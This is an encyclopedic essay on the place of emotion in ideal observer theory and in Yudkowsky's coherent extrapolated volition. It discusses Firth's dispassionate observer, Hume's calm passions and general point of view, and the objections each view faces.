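# Emotion in Ideal Observer Theory and in Extrapolated Volition

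## The two theories and the problem about feeling

Ideal observer theory is a family of views in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. On these views, an act is right if an ideal observer, an imagined judge with idealized knowledge and impartiality, would approve of it, and wrong if that judge would disapprove. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a very powerful AI. Roughly, the AI should aim at what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be.

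Both theories hold that people's actual approvals and wishes are a poor guide, because people are ignorant, hasty and biased. Both rely instead on what someone would approve of or wish for under better conditions. They differ over emotion. The best-known version of the ideal observer is dispassionate, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) begins with the loves, hatreds and fears that people already have.

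### The ideal observer

David Hume and Adam Smith both explained moral judgment through the feelings of a spectator who corrects for his own position. Scholars dispute whether either of them held an ideal observer theory in the modern sense, but Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, counts them at least as clear precursors. The modern version comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* appeared in 1952. His analysis, which Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, sums up in a line, has this general form:

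*"x is right" means that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions.*

Other ethical words can replace "right" in the formula, each with its own reaction. The reaction that makes an act right or wrong, such as approval or disapproval, is called the ethically significant reaction. The formula leaves open what the observer is like and what the reaction is, and either can involve emotion.

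As Kawall stresses, ideal observer theory holds that acts are right because an ideal observer would favour them. The observer does not discover a rightness that was already there, the way a detective identifies a thief who was already guilty. Philosophers often compare this to a view of colour on which for a thing to be red just is for it to look red to normal people in normal light.

Firth gave his observer six traits:

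- **Omniscient** about non-ethical facts: the observer knows everything except what is right and wrong, which has to come out of the reaction.
- **Omnipercipient**: the observer can imagine vividly and at once everything relevant, including what others experience.
- **Disinterested**: the observer has no interests that favour particular persons or things as such. (This does not mean uninterested.)
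- **Dispassionate**: the observer has no emotions directed at particular persons as such or, on a stronger reading, no emotions at all.
- **Consistent**: the observer reacts to the same act in the same way every time.
- **Normal** in all other respects: the observer is otherwise an ordinary human being.

Firth remarked that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. This invites the objection that nobody could know what this being would feel. Kawall replies that the theory explains what rightness is and does not require anyone to think like an ideal observer. We can predict how a bat will behave if we have good methods, even though we lack echolocation. Similarly, a person with decent information and a decent character can often predict an ideal observer's reaction without sharing the observer's state of mind. So although Firth's ideal observer is dispassionate,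 people do not have to suppress their feelings to form a moral opinion.

### Why a reaction, and why a calm one

An analysis of rightness need not refer to an observer's reactions. A utilitarian, for example, can define the right act as the one that produces the most happiness. Richard Brandt, who discussed Firth's theory in print in 1955, listed seven merits of Firth's approach, and Kawall quotes the list in full.

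Several of the theory's merits concern objectivity. It allows all the facts that we take to be relevant on reflection to count as relevant to ethics, and it makes moral opinions correct or incorrect and open to objective criticism. It accounts for our habit of seeking advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and for our readiness to drop earlier opinions once we trace them to self-interest, inconsistency or lack of information. It also explains how the acts we call right can have so little in common, and how two people can agree about the nature of an act and still disagree about its morality. Brandt thought Firth's analysis did better than the emotive theory, on which moral judgments express the speaker's attitudes, because it gives a satisfactory account of what makes a fact ethically relevant and allows that a person can judge an act wrong without having any unfavourable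 attitude to it.

The fourth merit on Brandt's list is that Firth's theory explains why we bring our feelings, above all our sympathies, into ethical reflection, and why we are right to. It also explains why philosophers have thought moral experience "distinctively a union of cognition and emotion". The explanation is easy to reconstruct. If rightness depends on how an informed and impartial person would react, our own sympathy is a rough sample of the reaction that determines what is right. If rightness were instead a property like mass, the pity we feel when we think about a cruel act would be a side effect of moral thinking, and a person who felt nothing might do that thinking just as well.

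The theory has this merit only if the observer's reaction is something like our feelings. If the observer registered the facts and felt nothing, our sympathies would remain as unexplained as before.

Circularity is a second reason to look for something other than a judgment. If the observer's reaction were the belief that the act is right, "x is right" would mean that an ideal observer would believe x to be right. The reaction therefore has to be some other kind of attitude. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, avoids this by excluding what he calls truth-oriented attitudes, those whose only standard of correctness is truth, and allowing all others. Feelings are then allowed, but desires or preferences might be too, and it is an open question whether a desire requires any feeling.

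The case for calm is more familiar. Suppose a judge has to try an old friend for assault. She knows the law and has read every document, but she finds her friend's story easier to believe than the victim's, and a guilty verdict would hurt her. Most people would want another judge. As New Law Journal reported, Lord Browne-Wilkinson distinguished two ways in which a judge can fall short of impartiality. English law automatically disqualifies a judge with a financial or proprietary interest in the outcome, because he is in effect judging his own cause. Friendship with a party does not automatically disqualify a judge, but it may raise a suspicion that he is not impartial, and a court then applies a separate test for apparent bias. The two grounds correspond to two of Firth's traits, disinterestedness and dispassion. The match isn't exact, because a friend usually has something at stake as well.

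The friend's feelings for this man in particular are the reason she should not try the case. Nobody would remove her because assault angers her, or because she pities people who have been beaten. The everyday argument therefore gives a good reason to exclude particular emotions, meaning emotions toward an individual as that individual, such as friendship, jealousy or personal hatred. It gives much less reason to exclude anger at a kind of act, and no obvious reason to exclude emotion as a whole.

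### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The puzzle about feeling comes from putting these commitments side by side:

1. The verdict is a reaction. What makes an act right or wrong is how an ideal observer would respond to it.
2. The reaction is a feeling, or involves one.
3. The observer is dispassionate.

Any two of these are compatible. With all three, and with "dispassionate" in the strong sense of having no emotion, the observer has no way to react. If no ideal observer would ever approve or disapprove of anything, then on Firth's analysis every sentence of the form "x is right" or "x is wrong" is false.

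One could give up the first claim and treat the observer as a reliable detector of moral facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes. The observer's calm would then be harmless, but the theory would become a form of moral realism, the view that such facts exist, and would lose its distinctive feature.

The second claim is central to sentimentalism, a long-standing family of views on which moral judgments or moral facts depend on human feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, the Earl of Shaftesbury, writing in the early 18th century, held that we morally judge the affection behind an action, and that on reflection we can come to have a further affection toward that affection. Approval would then be this second feeling. C. D. Broad was even more explicit in 1944, when he analysed "that act is right" as a claim that the act would evoke a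 "moral pro-emotion" in any human being who contemplated it. Anyone who denies the second claim needs to explain what approval without feeling is, and what happens to Brandt's fourth merit.

That leaves the third claim, which most writers on the problem revise. They either weaken "dispassionate" enough to allow some feeling or replace it with another trait.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Firth wanted to know what moral statements mean, whereas Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wanted to choose a goal for a machine that might become far more capable than its makers. He did not trust any programmer, himself included, to write down the correct moral principles on the first attempt, so he proposed that the machine work out what people would want.

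Yudkowsky uses a person's "volition" to mean what that person would choose if better informed and more reflective, rather than what they actually choose. In his example, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, so someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has not helped him.

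CEV applies the idea to everyone. Yudkowsky describes it as our wish under four conditions:

- if we "knew more", as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
- if we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better, as when another week's thought turns up a simpler plan;
- if we "were more the people we wished we were", without the parts of ourselves that we would change if we could;
- if we "had grown up farther together", since people form their wishes in company and not alone in a padded cell.

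The AI should act only where the resulting wishes converge and cohere. According to the discussion site LessWrong, people now often use the term more loosely to mean what an idealized version of a single person would want, with no AI involved.

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the feelings belong to the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, and there is no separate judge. Their emotions are part of what the AI starts from, and may deepen, fade or drop out during the extrapolation. In ideal observer theory, by contrast, an emotion is part of the observer's verdict, if it has any role at all.

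The two theories are still similar. Yudkowsky writes that he can only take the reply he would give under his four conditions "and call it the right answer", which is nearly an ideal observer analysis with an improved version of himself as the observer. He also faces a version of the problem about feeling, because his procedure is meant to carry over human emotion along with moral argument, yet it must exclude some emotions or it would give people what they want in a rage.

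### Three jobs for emotion

Arguments about emotion in these theories go wrong when one side is thinking of emotions that distort a verdict and the other is thinking of emotions that form it. An emotion can play at least three roles.

Emotion can distort judgment, as when a judge's affection for the accused biases her reading of the evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he felt less hatred, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

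Emotion can constitute the moral verdict. On Broad's analysis, an act's rightness is just its power to evoke a certain emotion in suitable people. Smith held a similar view of propriety. Campbell quotes him as saying that to approve of another person's passions is the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize with them.

Emotion can also be evidence of what matters. Kawall explains that ordinary people can know what an ideal observer would think of torture because torture will produce a negative attitude in the observer "just as it does in us". On his account, our revulsion does not make torture wrong, but it is a good sign that the observer would feel the same. Yudkowsky relies on emotion in this way when he hopes that CEV will look far enough ahead to find the "gasp of horrified realization" with which later generations recognize some ordinary practice of ours as a crime.

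Ben-Moshe makes the same distinction between responses that constitute what is right and responses that are only evidence of it. A feeling that is only evidence can be mistaken. But if the observer's approval constitutes rightness, the observer cannot approve wrongly, and the only possible errors are in other people's beliefs about the observer.

The same emotion can both bias a person and inform her. The judge's friendship with the accused disqualifies her from trying the case, but it may also have taught her things about them that no stranger knows, and a court might welcome her as a witness.

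### Four positions

Firth's answer is an observer who has no emotions toward particular people or things as such. This removes the feelings that distort judgment, but it is unclear whether enough of an ordinary human being remains to react.

Hume, Smith and Brandt describe an observer who feels, but calmly. Hume called a feeling that moves us while causing little felt disturbance a calm passion. If approval is one of these, "dispassionate" need only mean free of agitation and bias.

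Others build warmth or good character into the observer. Campbell's observer is benevolent and cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures, and Kawall considers a virtuous one. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, departs furthest from Firth. She argues that the being who has the ideal reaction must be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp.

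Yudkowsky extrapolates people's own emotions instead of using an ideal observer, so he doesn't have to explain how a being without passion could approve of anything. But he still needs to say who decides that Fred's hatred should go and his wish to be rid of it should stay.

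## Firth: an observer without personal emotions

Firth based his ideal observer on the objections that people already make to one another's moral opinions. Suppose a woman condemns a man for missing his mother's funeral. A friend might point out that he was in hospital that day, that she has never been poor and can't imagine how hard it would have been for him to pay the fare, that she is his ex-wife, or that she excused her brother for the same thing last year. Each complaint points to a fault in how she reached her opinion, whatever the opinion is, and we trust her more if she can show that she doesn't have that fault. An ideal observer is someone against whom no such complaint could succeed.

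Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, a Polish study of whether the theory escapes relativism, calls Firth's method idealization. Firth takes what we expect of anyone who thinks honestly about a moral question and carries it to the limit. The sixth trait, normality, follows from this method, because the observer is an improved version of an ordinary person. Jaśtal counts the capacity to react emotionally among the human traits that the observer must share with us. The observer may differ from us only in how perfectly it has these traits and in the circumstances in which it shows them. On this reading, Firth's observer keeps human emotional life in a corrected form.

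The method also limits which traits Firth can put on the list. He cannot stipulate that the observer reacts correctly, because the observer's reactions are what make a moral opinion correct. As Ben-Moshe notes, such an account is circular if it defines the right conditions as those under which people get the right results. We must be able to recognize each trait in a person before settling any moral question.

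Firth required the ideal observer to know every non-ethical fact, because he saw no weaker condition that would guarantee knowledge of the relevant ones. Brandt thought that a being who knew everything would be too unlike us, and proposed an observer who knows only the relevant facts, meaning those that would change the observer's reaction if they came to light. Firth answered that Brandt had brought in a second observer without noticing. Someone has to know all the facts to tell which ones would change the first observer's reaction, and that would be the omniscient observer Brandt wanted to avoid. An observer with gaps in knowledge may also hold false beliefs about how much the known facts matter.

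He left the virtues off the list for similar reasons of economy. He considered adding love and compassion but, in a passage Campbell quotes, said he did not think that having them makes anyone "necessarily a better moral judge, however superior as a person". He thought they help a judge through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and the observer already has both. For example, a nurse who loves her patients may notice that one of them is frightened and hiding it, and Firth's observer would notice this without loving anybody. If he is right, the observer can know what personal emotions teach us without having those emotions.

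### Interests and emotions that need a name

Firth's treatment of emotion makes most sense in light of the absolutism named in the title of his article, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Campbell explains that, for Firth, an absolutist theory is one that is not relativistic, and a relativistic theory is one that essentially contains egocentric terms, words like "I" and "now" whose meaning varies with the speaker. If "theft is wrong" meant "I disapprove of theft", a thief and his victim could give opposite verdicts and both speak truly, because each would be describing his own attitude. Firth's analysis refers to any ideal observer rather than to the speaker, so the thief and his victim do contradict each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the ground that it ties moral truth to an agent's mental state and still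 leaves room for people to disagree.

But taking "I" out of the definition is not enough. If one ideal observer were fond of the thief and another of the victim, they would react differently to the same theft, and "any ideal observer would disapprove" would be false of many acts that we think wrong. So Firth also had to rule out personal attachments in the observer.

Jaśtal explains why it is not enough to say that the observer is impartial. In ordinary life an impartial person sets aside her own wishes and applies some standard, as a referee applies the rules of the game. The ideal observer has no standard to apply, because nothing is right or wrong prior to the observer's reactions. If impartiality instead meant not being swayed by irrelevant facts, the requirement would exclude no possible observer, because on this theory the relevant facts are just the ones that sway the observer.

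Firth's solution was to define partiality by its form. He began with what he called essentially particular properties, which nobody can define without using a proper name or an egocentric term. Being my sister is one, and so is living in Leeds. Being somebody's sister and living in a cold city are general properties, which any number of people could have. He then used this idea to say what it is to have a particular interest in a thing. A person has such an interest in x if three things are true:

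1. She desires x.
2. She believes that x has some essentially particular property.
3. If she did not believe this, she would not desire x, or would desire it less.

Suppose two people want the government to build a hospital in Leeds. One wants it there because Leeds is her home, and she would not care about it if it were planned for Hull instead. The other wants it there because Leeds has the most untreated patients, and he would want it in Hull just as much if Hull had the most. They desire the same thing, and both believe the hospital would be in Leeds. Only the woman meets the third condition, so only she has a particular interest. A disinterested observer may have any number of interests like the man's, but none like the woman's.

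Dispassion is the same idea applied to emotions. In the definition that Jaśtal quotes, the observer is dispassionate in being incapable of particular emotions, such as jealousy, self-love, personal hatred and others that are directed at particular individuals as such. The words "as such" matter because most emotions are directed at some individual. If I pity a man because he is hungry, I would just as readily pity anyone else who was as hungry and as blameless. If I pity him because he is my old schoolfriend, and would not pity a stranger in the same state, my pity is particular. We can therefore classify an emotion by finding the belief that supports it and checking whether we can state that belief without a name or an "I". Emotions toward a kind of act pass this test easily. If I am indignant at a bully only because he bullies, I would be indignant at any other bully too.

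Firth needs dispassion as well as disinterestedness because an emotion can be personal even when the person feeling it has no interests at stake. We would not want a man on the jury at the trial of a former business partner he hates, even if he wants nothing from the partner and will never deal with him again.

### A theft, judged twice

Owen and Clare lodge in the same house. Owen takes £600 of rent money from Clare's desk, then spends the evening helping her look for it. He lets her conclude that she lost it herself. Clare's brother Martin hears what happened and is furious.

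He is furious for several reasons. Clare is his sister. He lent her £200 of the money and wants it back. He has always been jealous of Owen's friendship with her and has hated Owen since a quarrel some years ago. He is also appalled that anyone could sit beside a frightened woman and let her blame herself.

Now suppose Martin learns that he misheard the names. He has never met the thief or the victim's brother, but the rest of the story is true. He no longer has any reason to feel jealousy or hatred, and his £200 is safe. He will care less about the victim than he did when he thought she was Clare. But he will probably still be appalled by the evening of pretended searching, because that reaction did not depend on who anyone was.

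Real anger does not divide neatly in this way, and Martin could not say how much of his was on Clare's account. The third condition covers mixed cases, since it is enough that he would feel the emotion less. By that standard his anger as a whole is particular, although it has a general element that he could keep. To get from Martin to the ideal observer, we have to remove whatever depends on who the people are.

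The observer knows things that Martin doesn't, such as whether Owen was in debt to somebody dangerous and whether he meant to put the money back. The observer also imagines the evening both as Clare, going through the same drawer for the fourth time, and as Owen, watching her do it. The observer feels an aversion to deceiving someone in that state about a loss one has caused, and would feel it whoever Clare and Owen were. The observer may well agree with Martin that Owen acted wrongly but disagree about how badly, since Martin has not tried to see the evening from Owen's side.

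Kinship still affects the observer's verdict. If Owen were Clare's own brother, most of us would think the theft worse. The observer can react in the same way, because robbing one's own sister is a general kind of act, describable without naming anybody. The observer's reaction leaves out only the property of being *Martin's* sister. The observer can also approve of Martin for taking Clare's side, despite having no family ties, because standing up for one's sister is a general kind of act too. So Firth's theory denies personal emotions to the observer without implying that people ought to be free of them.

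### What the reaction can be

Firth's general formula specifies only that the observer reacts "in such and such a way". Jaśtal groups the theory with those that define ethical terms through psychological reactions, broadly understood to include feelings, desires, approval, pleasure and pain. He adds that the observer stands entirely outside the situation and is connected to it only by an emotional response. The model for this observer is the ideal observer of classical epistemology, who perceives the world without disturbing it.

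There are two main ways to fill in the formula. On the simpler one, the reaction is a feeling of approval or disapproval, such as the aversion to Owen's pretence. On the other, it is an experience of the act as demanded or ruled out. If an old man is struggling to stay upright on a crowded bus, giving him your seat may strike you as called for before you have thought of any rule, and perhaps without a noticeable emotion. Someone who hears a tune stop one note before the end has a similar experience with no moral content, in which the last note seems to be missing and the silence seems wrong. On this second view, an act is a duty if it would strike any ideal observer as called for in this way.

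In either case, the reaction cannot be the belief that the act is wrong, since the definition would then be circular. "Owen's act was wrong" would mean that an observer would believe that Owen's act was wrong. Applying the definition again gives an observer who would believe that an observer would believe that Owen's act was wrong, and the word "wrong" remains however often we repeat the step. A feeling avoids this regress because a person can recoil from something without first having a theory about it.

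The experience of demand is the riskier choice here. "Demanded" is close in meaning to "obligatory", so a critic can say that experiencing an act as demanded is just believing that one ought to do it. The defender has to identify the experience by what it is like to have it, which may be possible. A wall can look red to us while we know that it is white and the light is red, so the look is different from the belief. Similarly, a person can feel that he has to go back and check the stove while believing that there is no reason to. Approval has a milder form of the same problem. People also approve of soups and haircuts, so the theory has to distinguish moral approval without using the word "moral".

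### Weak dispassion, strong dispassion and calm

The definition Jaśtal quotes gives the weak sense of "dispassionate". An observer who is dispassionate only in this sense can be disgusted by what Owen did, and can approve and disapprove like anyone else. The puzzle about how the observer can react at all arises only in the strong sense, in which the observer has no emotions.

Even in the strong sense, there is no puzzle if the observer's reaction need not be an emotion. An observer with no emotions might still experience an act as ruled out, if an experience of demand can occur without emotion. The bus example gives this some support, although a defender of feeling would say that the passenger is moved more than he notices. A philosopher who insists on the strong sense therefore has good reason to prefer the demand view.

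Firth's method gives him no reason to want the strong sense, because everyday complaints about bias, as in the case of the judge and her old friend, are mostly about particular emotions. The strong sense also fits poorly with normality. It would not strictly contradict that trait, since the observer is normal only in the respects that the list leaves open. But the observer was made human so that its reaction would be an improved version of ours, and a being who had never felt anything would have no reaction of ours to improve.

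Firth does not include calm among the observer's six traits, and the phrase "in a calm frame of mind" is Brandt's. When people complain that someone is "too emotional" to judge, they sometimes mean that she is upset, whoever she is upset about, and this complaint seems to call for a calm observer. Weak dispassion restricts the beliefs an emotion can rest on but does not limit how strong the emotion can be. Firth's definition therefore allows the observer to be shaking with rage at Owen, provided that the observer would be just as angry at anyone else who did the same.

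Firth can explain most of our distrust of rage without adding calm to his list of the observer's traits. An enraged person overlooks facts, cannot see the other side, and thinks differently the next morning. Firth's observer overlooks no facts because it is omniscient, sees every side because it is omnipercipient, and will react the same way tomorrow because it is consistent. It therefore has the main benefits of calm, whether or not it is calm. These traits may still not be enough, since a person could see everything clearly and steadily and yet respond disproportionately. Firth would have to say either that normal people with full knowledge don't do this, or that a response they would all have is not disproportionate.

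### Two objections to the filter

One objection, which Jaśtal credits to the philosopher Jonathan Harrison, is that Firth's definitions exclude too much. Harrison asked why the observer should treat two situations alike if they differ only in which individuals are involved. The answer that seems obvious to most of us is a principle held by Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian. He held that if a kind of conduct is right for me and wrong for someone else, the two cases must differ in some way other than our being different people. But this looks like a moral principle. On Firth's theory, moral principles hold because of how the observer would react, yet here one seems to decide who may be the observer.

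Firth can reply that he took the principle from the way we use moral words. Someone who says "it was wrong because it was done to *my* sister, and would have been fine otherwise" has misunderstood what kind of opinion we asked for, rather than given an unusual moral opinion. F. C. Sharp similarly treated the principle as true by virtue of meaning. Jaśtal finds this too controversial to take for granted, and notes that Sharp offered no proof. Treating the principle this way still fits Firth's project, because he was analyzing what moral statements mean and could properly include a feature of that meaning.

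The more damaging objection is that the definitions exclude too little. Jaśtal questions whether all generalizable features of a situation matter morally, even if we agree that only generalizable features can. The observer cannot hate Owen for being Owen, but could hate all left-handed people equally, and would then hate anyone who turned out to be left-handed. This hatred passes the test for dispassion because left-handedness is a general property, which can be defined without a name or an "I". A corresponding desire that left-handed people should suffer passes the test for disinterestedness. If every ideal observer felt this way, persecuting the left-handed would be right.

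The test does exclude some hatreds of groups. Being French cannot be defined without mentioning France, so hatred of people for being French rests on an essentially particular property, and the observer cannot have it. The test excludes patriotism for the same reason. But it allows contempt for the poor or the disabled. It can even allow hatred of the French, if the person would say he hates them for their arrogance and would hate anyone else as arrogant. So whether the test excludes a hatred has very little to do with how bad it is.

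Firth cannot fix this by adding that the observer feels no hostility toward any class of people. The observer's reaction to Owen is also hostility toward a class, people who deceive the frightened. If we ban all hostility toward classes, we lose the responses that the theory depends on. If we ban hostility toward the left-handed but allow it toward the cruel, we have to explain the difference, and the natural explanation is that cruelty matters morally and handedness does not. But that is a moral judgment, and on Firth's theory the observer's reactions are supposed to settle moral judgments.

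So Firth's reply has to come from the traits already on the list, mainly full knowledge. Hatred of a class usually rests on beliefs about its members: that they steal, that they spread disease, that they are the reason the hater lost his job. An omniscient observer holds such beliefs only if they are true, and knows which members they are true of. Some of these hatreds are really personal ones. A man who was cheated by one landlord and now hates all landlords might not hate them if he saw clearly where the feeling came from. Nor can the observer hate a class for being morally inferior, because the observer has no moral beliefs before reacting.

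Some hatred might survive all this. People feel disgust at physical deformity without believing anything false about it. Omnipercipience bears on this case because the observer vividly imagines being the person whom others find disgusting, including what it is like to enter a room and watch faces change, and does so for every such person at once. Most of us find it hard to go on despising someone whose day we have imagined in that much detail. Ben-Moshe, writing on Adam Smith, similarly argues that a spectator among slaveholders may take "all concerned" to mean only other slaveholders, whereas a universal spectator puts no limit on whose perspective counts. Firth's observer cannot leave anyone out either. Still, someone who hates a class of people need not overlook anybody, since a torturer may know very well what his victim feels and enjoy it.

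How well the reply works depends on what imagining involves. Jaśtal assumes that the observer has to feel what the person in the situation actually feels. An observer who shared the victim's humiliation in this way could hardly enjoy it. But Jaśtal also warns that an observer who identifies so closely with everyone may have no independent reaction left. If the observer only has to form an accurate picture of what the victim feels, he keeps a reaction of his own, but it may be a hateful one.

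Consistency rules out only some haters, such as one who condemns theft one day and excuses it the next. It also rules out one who hates left-handed people but makes an exception for his left-handed daughter, although dispassion would already exclude him. But a hater who always condemns theft from right-handed people and always excuses theft from left-handed people is consistent. If we object that these are really the same act, he can reply that the victims differ, and to call that difference irrelevant we would again need a judgment about what matters.

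Firth could also appeal to the clause about normality and say that normal people don't hate the left-handed. But contempt for some class of people has been usual in many societies, so this reply fails if "normal" means "usual in a given society". Jaśtal reads Firth's supporters as meaning an ordinary human being considered apart from any period or culture. This assumes that such a person has definite reactions. We might also be tempted to leave hatred out of the description because we disapprove of it, which would make the account circular again.

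This leaves the plausible psychological prediction that no one who knew everything, could imagine everyone's experience and had no personal ties would hate people for belonging to a class of this sort. Brandt thought that such observers might disagree. Firth replied that no psychological or ethnological research could show that ignorance, personal interest and failure to understand others are insufficient to explain the moral differences we find. The same defence applies to hatred, since anyone who hates a class in real life has at least one of these failings. As Jaśtal points out, however, we cannot test such claims either way, because when we imagine an ideal observer's reaction we are extrapolating from our own.

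Firth relies on psychology to predict what an ideal observer would favour, and whether that is enough depends on what one wants from the theory. Many people think that persecuting the left-handed would be wrong even if every ideal observer favoured it, and they will take this reliance as proof that his analysis is mistaken. Firth can answer that they are imagining a less than ideal observer, such as a well-informed bigot, and that they are confident persecution is wrong because they know how an informed and sympathetic person responds to it. But his view implies that if such people had responded with hatred of the left-handed, persecuting them would not have been wrong.

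## Calm feeling: Hume, Smith and Brandt

Firth's definition of dispassion does not require the observer to be calm, though many people would say that a good judge should be. The Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith, in the 18th century, and Richard Brandt, in 1959, each described a judge of roughly this kind. All three judges have feelings, but they feel calmly and correct for their own position, so their verdicts do not depend on who their friends are or how near they were to the event.

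### Calm and violent passions

In *Division of the Subject*, which opens the second book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume divided emotions into calm and violent ones. He classed the sense of beauty or ugliness in an action as calm, and love, hatred, grief, joy, pride and humility as violent. "Violent" refers only to how much the emotion disturbs the person. He admitted that the division was "far from being exact", because poetry and music can send people into raptures, while love or grief can fade until we hardly notice it. The same emotion can therefore be calm at one time and violent at another.

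Calm passions, like reasoning, cause almost no noticeable emotion, so people who go by how things feel mistake them for reasoning. Hume's examples were certain instincts, such as benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children, along with our general desire for good and aversion to evil. A woman who has paid into a pension every month for thirty years feels nothing much when the money leaves her account, and says she does it because it is sensible. On Hume's view, she wants to be comfortable when she is old, and reason just tells her how much to save. He thought that reason alone cannot move anyone to act and so cannot hold a passion back either. When we say that someone's reason got the better of her anger, a calm passion got the better of a violent one.

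If this is right, we should be careful with the word "dispassionate". A visitor to a court who reports that the judge showed no emotion has noticed only that she wasn't agitated. The judge may have pitied the victim and hated cruelty the whole time. The idea of a perfect judge with no emotions may come partly from mistaking a lack of agitation for a lack of feeling.

According to Hume, a calm passion need not be weak, because passions do not move us in proportion to the disturbance they cause. When a passion has become a settled principle of action, nothing in the person resists it any longer, so it stops producing agitation. A father who has got up at five every morning for ten years to look after a disabled son may feel very little when the alarm goes off. His passion is still stronger than that of a man who feels a great deal as he screams at a referee but has forgotten it by supper. For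 Hume, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones.

Hume also noticed that the same good stirs a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. So anyone who wants to push someone into doing something will usually do better to work on their violent passions, for instance by bringing the good close.

### Correcting sympathy for distance

Hume thought that moral approval is a feeling that comes from sympathy, the process by which one person's feelings pass to another. *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* describes two ways this happens. We can infer a passion from someone's face and voice, and our idea of it becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. We can also start from the causes of a passion. Hume wrote that seeing the instruments laid out and the irons heated for surgery, which was then done without anaesthetic, would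 fill him with pity and terror before the operation began. In his view, we approve of a character trait when we share the pleasure of the people it benefits, and disapprove when we share the pain of the people it hurts.

Hume then raised an objection to his own theory that esteem comes from sympathy. We sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our compatriots than with foreigners, yet we think equally well of the same good qualities in China and in England. Since our esteem does not vary with our sympathy, it seems that it cannot come from sympathy.

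Hume answered that we correct our feelings the way we correct our eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we don't call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearby. A hard-working servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot we have only read about. We do not conclude that the servant is the better man, since we know that we would admire Brutus much more if we were as close to him.

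The corrected standpoint is what Hume called a general point of view. To take it up, we do three things:

1. We set aside our own interests and our own ties to the person we are judging.
2. We look at the "narrow circle" of people who have dealings with him, and sympathize with them.
3. We consider how a character like his usually affects such people, and ignore luck. A generous man in a dungeon can help nobody, but Hume thought him no less virtuous for that.

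We need such a standpoint because without it we could not talk to one another about people's characters. We would each praise whoever was useful to us and change our minds whenever our situation changed.

Hume wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language when the sentiments are hard to change. We blame a crime in a history book as much as one committed in our neighbourhood last week, but we are not as upset about it. He explained that when we blame them equally, we mean we know the old crime would stir equally strong disapproval if it were as near to us. On this account, a person can make a moral judgment while feeling almost nothing, because she is judging how people would feel from the right standpoint. This is close to the form of Firth's analysis, but Hume's observer is a much more ordinary person.

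Some of Hume's examples complicate his point that calm feelings need not be weak. He observed that a badly designed house can displease him even if he would not give a shilling to improve it, and that he can admire the strength of an enemy's fortifications while wishing them destroyed. Such feelings stay in the imagination and shape our taste without governing what we do. Much moral approval is like this, so it can be both calm and weak. Hume still thought that these fainter feelings partly offset self-interest in practice, because they are more constant.

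### Is Hume's judge an ideal observer?

Firth and John Rawls, the American political philosopher, both took Hume to be an early defender of ideal observer theory. Sayre-McCord (1994) argues in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* that they were mistaken. An ideal observer, as he describes it, is fully informed and completely impartial, and responds to a person's effects on everyone. Hume's spectator instead responds to the effects a person's character normally has on the people around them.

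Suppose a teacher encourages a shy pupil, who gains confidence, goes into politics and becomes a dictator. An observer who responds to all the actual consequences of the teacher's character has to take the dictatorship into account. A spectator who takes Hume's general point of view considers how kindness like hers usually affects pupils, colleagues and families, and approves of her.

Sayre-McCord thinks Hume was right to ask for less than an ideal observer. We need a moral standard to settle conflicts between people whose sympathies differ, and these conflicts can arise even without selfishness, as when two parents clash because each loves their own child. A standard can settle such conflicts only if people can use it. Sayre-McCord compares this to colour, which we judge by how things look to normally sighted people in daylight. That standard suits our eyes, and we might well change it if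 they came to detect ultraviolet light. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, so each party to a quarrel would have to estimate its reaction. He concedes that shared estimates might be enough to end some quarrels, but he expects people who disagree about the actual effects of someone's character to disagree in the same way about how the ideal observer would react to them.

Hume's spectator seems to neglect anyone outside the narrow circle. Kauppinen (2013) objects in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* that if we share only the circle's pleasures and pains, we will have to think Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, an excellent fellow, since he has no doubt been good to his cronies. The example is not quite fair, because Hume thought that we often have to judge a statesman by his effects on his whole country. A better example would be a prime minister who is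 good to his own country and ruinous to its neighbours. Sayre-McCord replies on Hume's behalf that anyone who wants to count everybody's pleasure must explain why we should care about people with whom we have no sympathy at all. Many readers will find this reply too lenient.

Problems also arise within a person's circle, and Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, collects several from earlier critics. A man may behave differently with his friends than with his staff, the people around him may be biased, and two spectators at different distances from the same circle may sympathize with it to different degrees. Sayre-McCord relies on Hume's claim that everyone has the same basic humanity, which responds alike to the same things once private interests are set aside. Ben-Moshe doubts this because people differ greatly in how benevolent they are. He proposes that spectators first sympathize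 with some of the people in some of a person's circles, and then talk to each other to fill gaps in what they know and spot biases in their sympathy. They can thus approach full and unbiased knowledge of how the person affects everyone he deals with.

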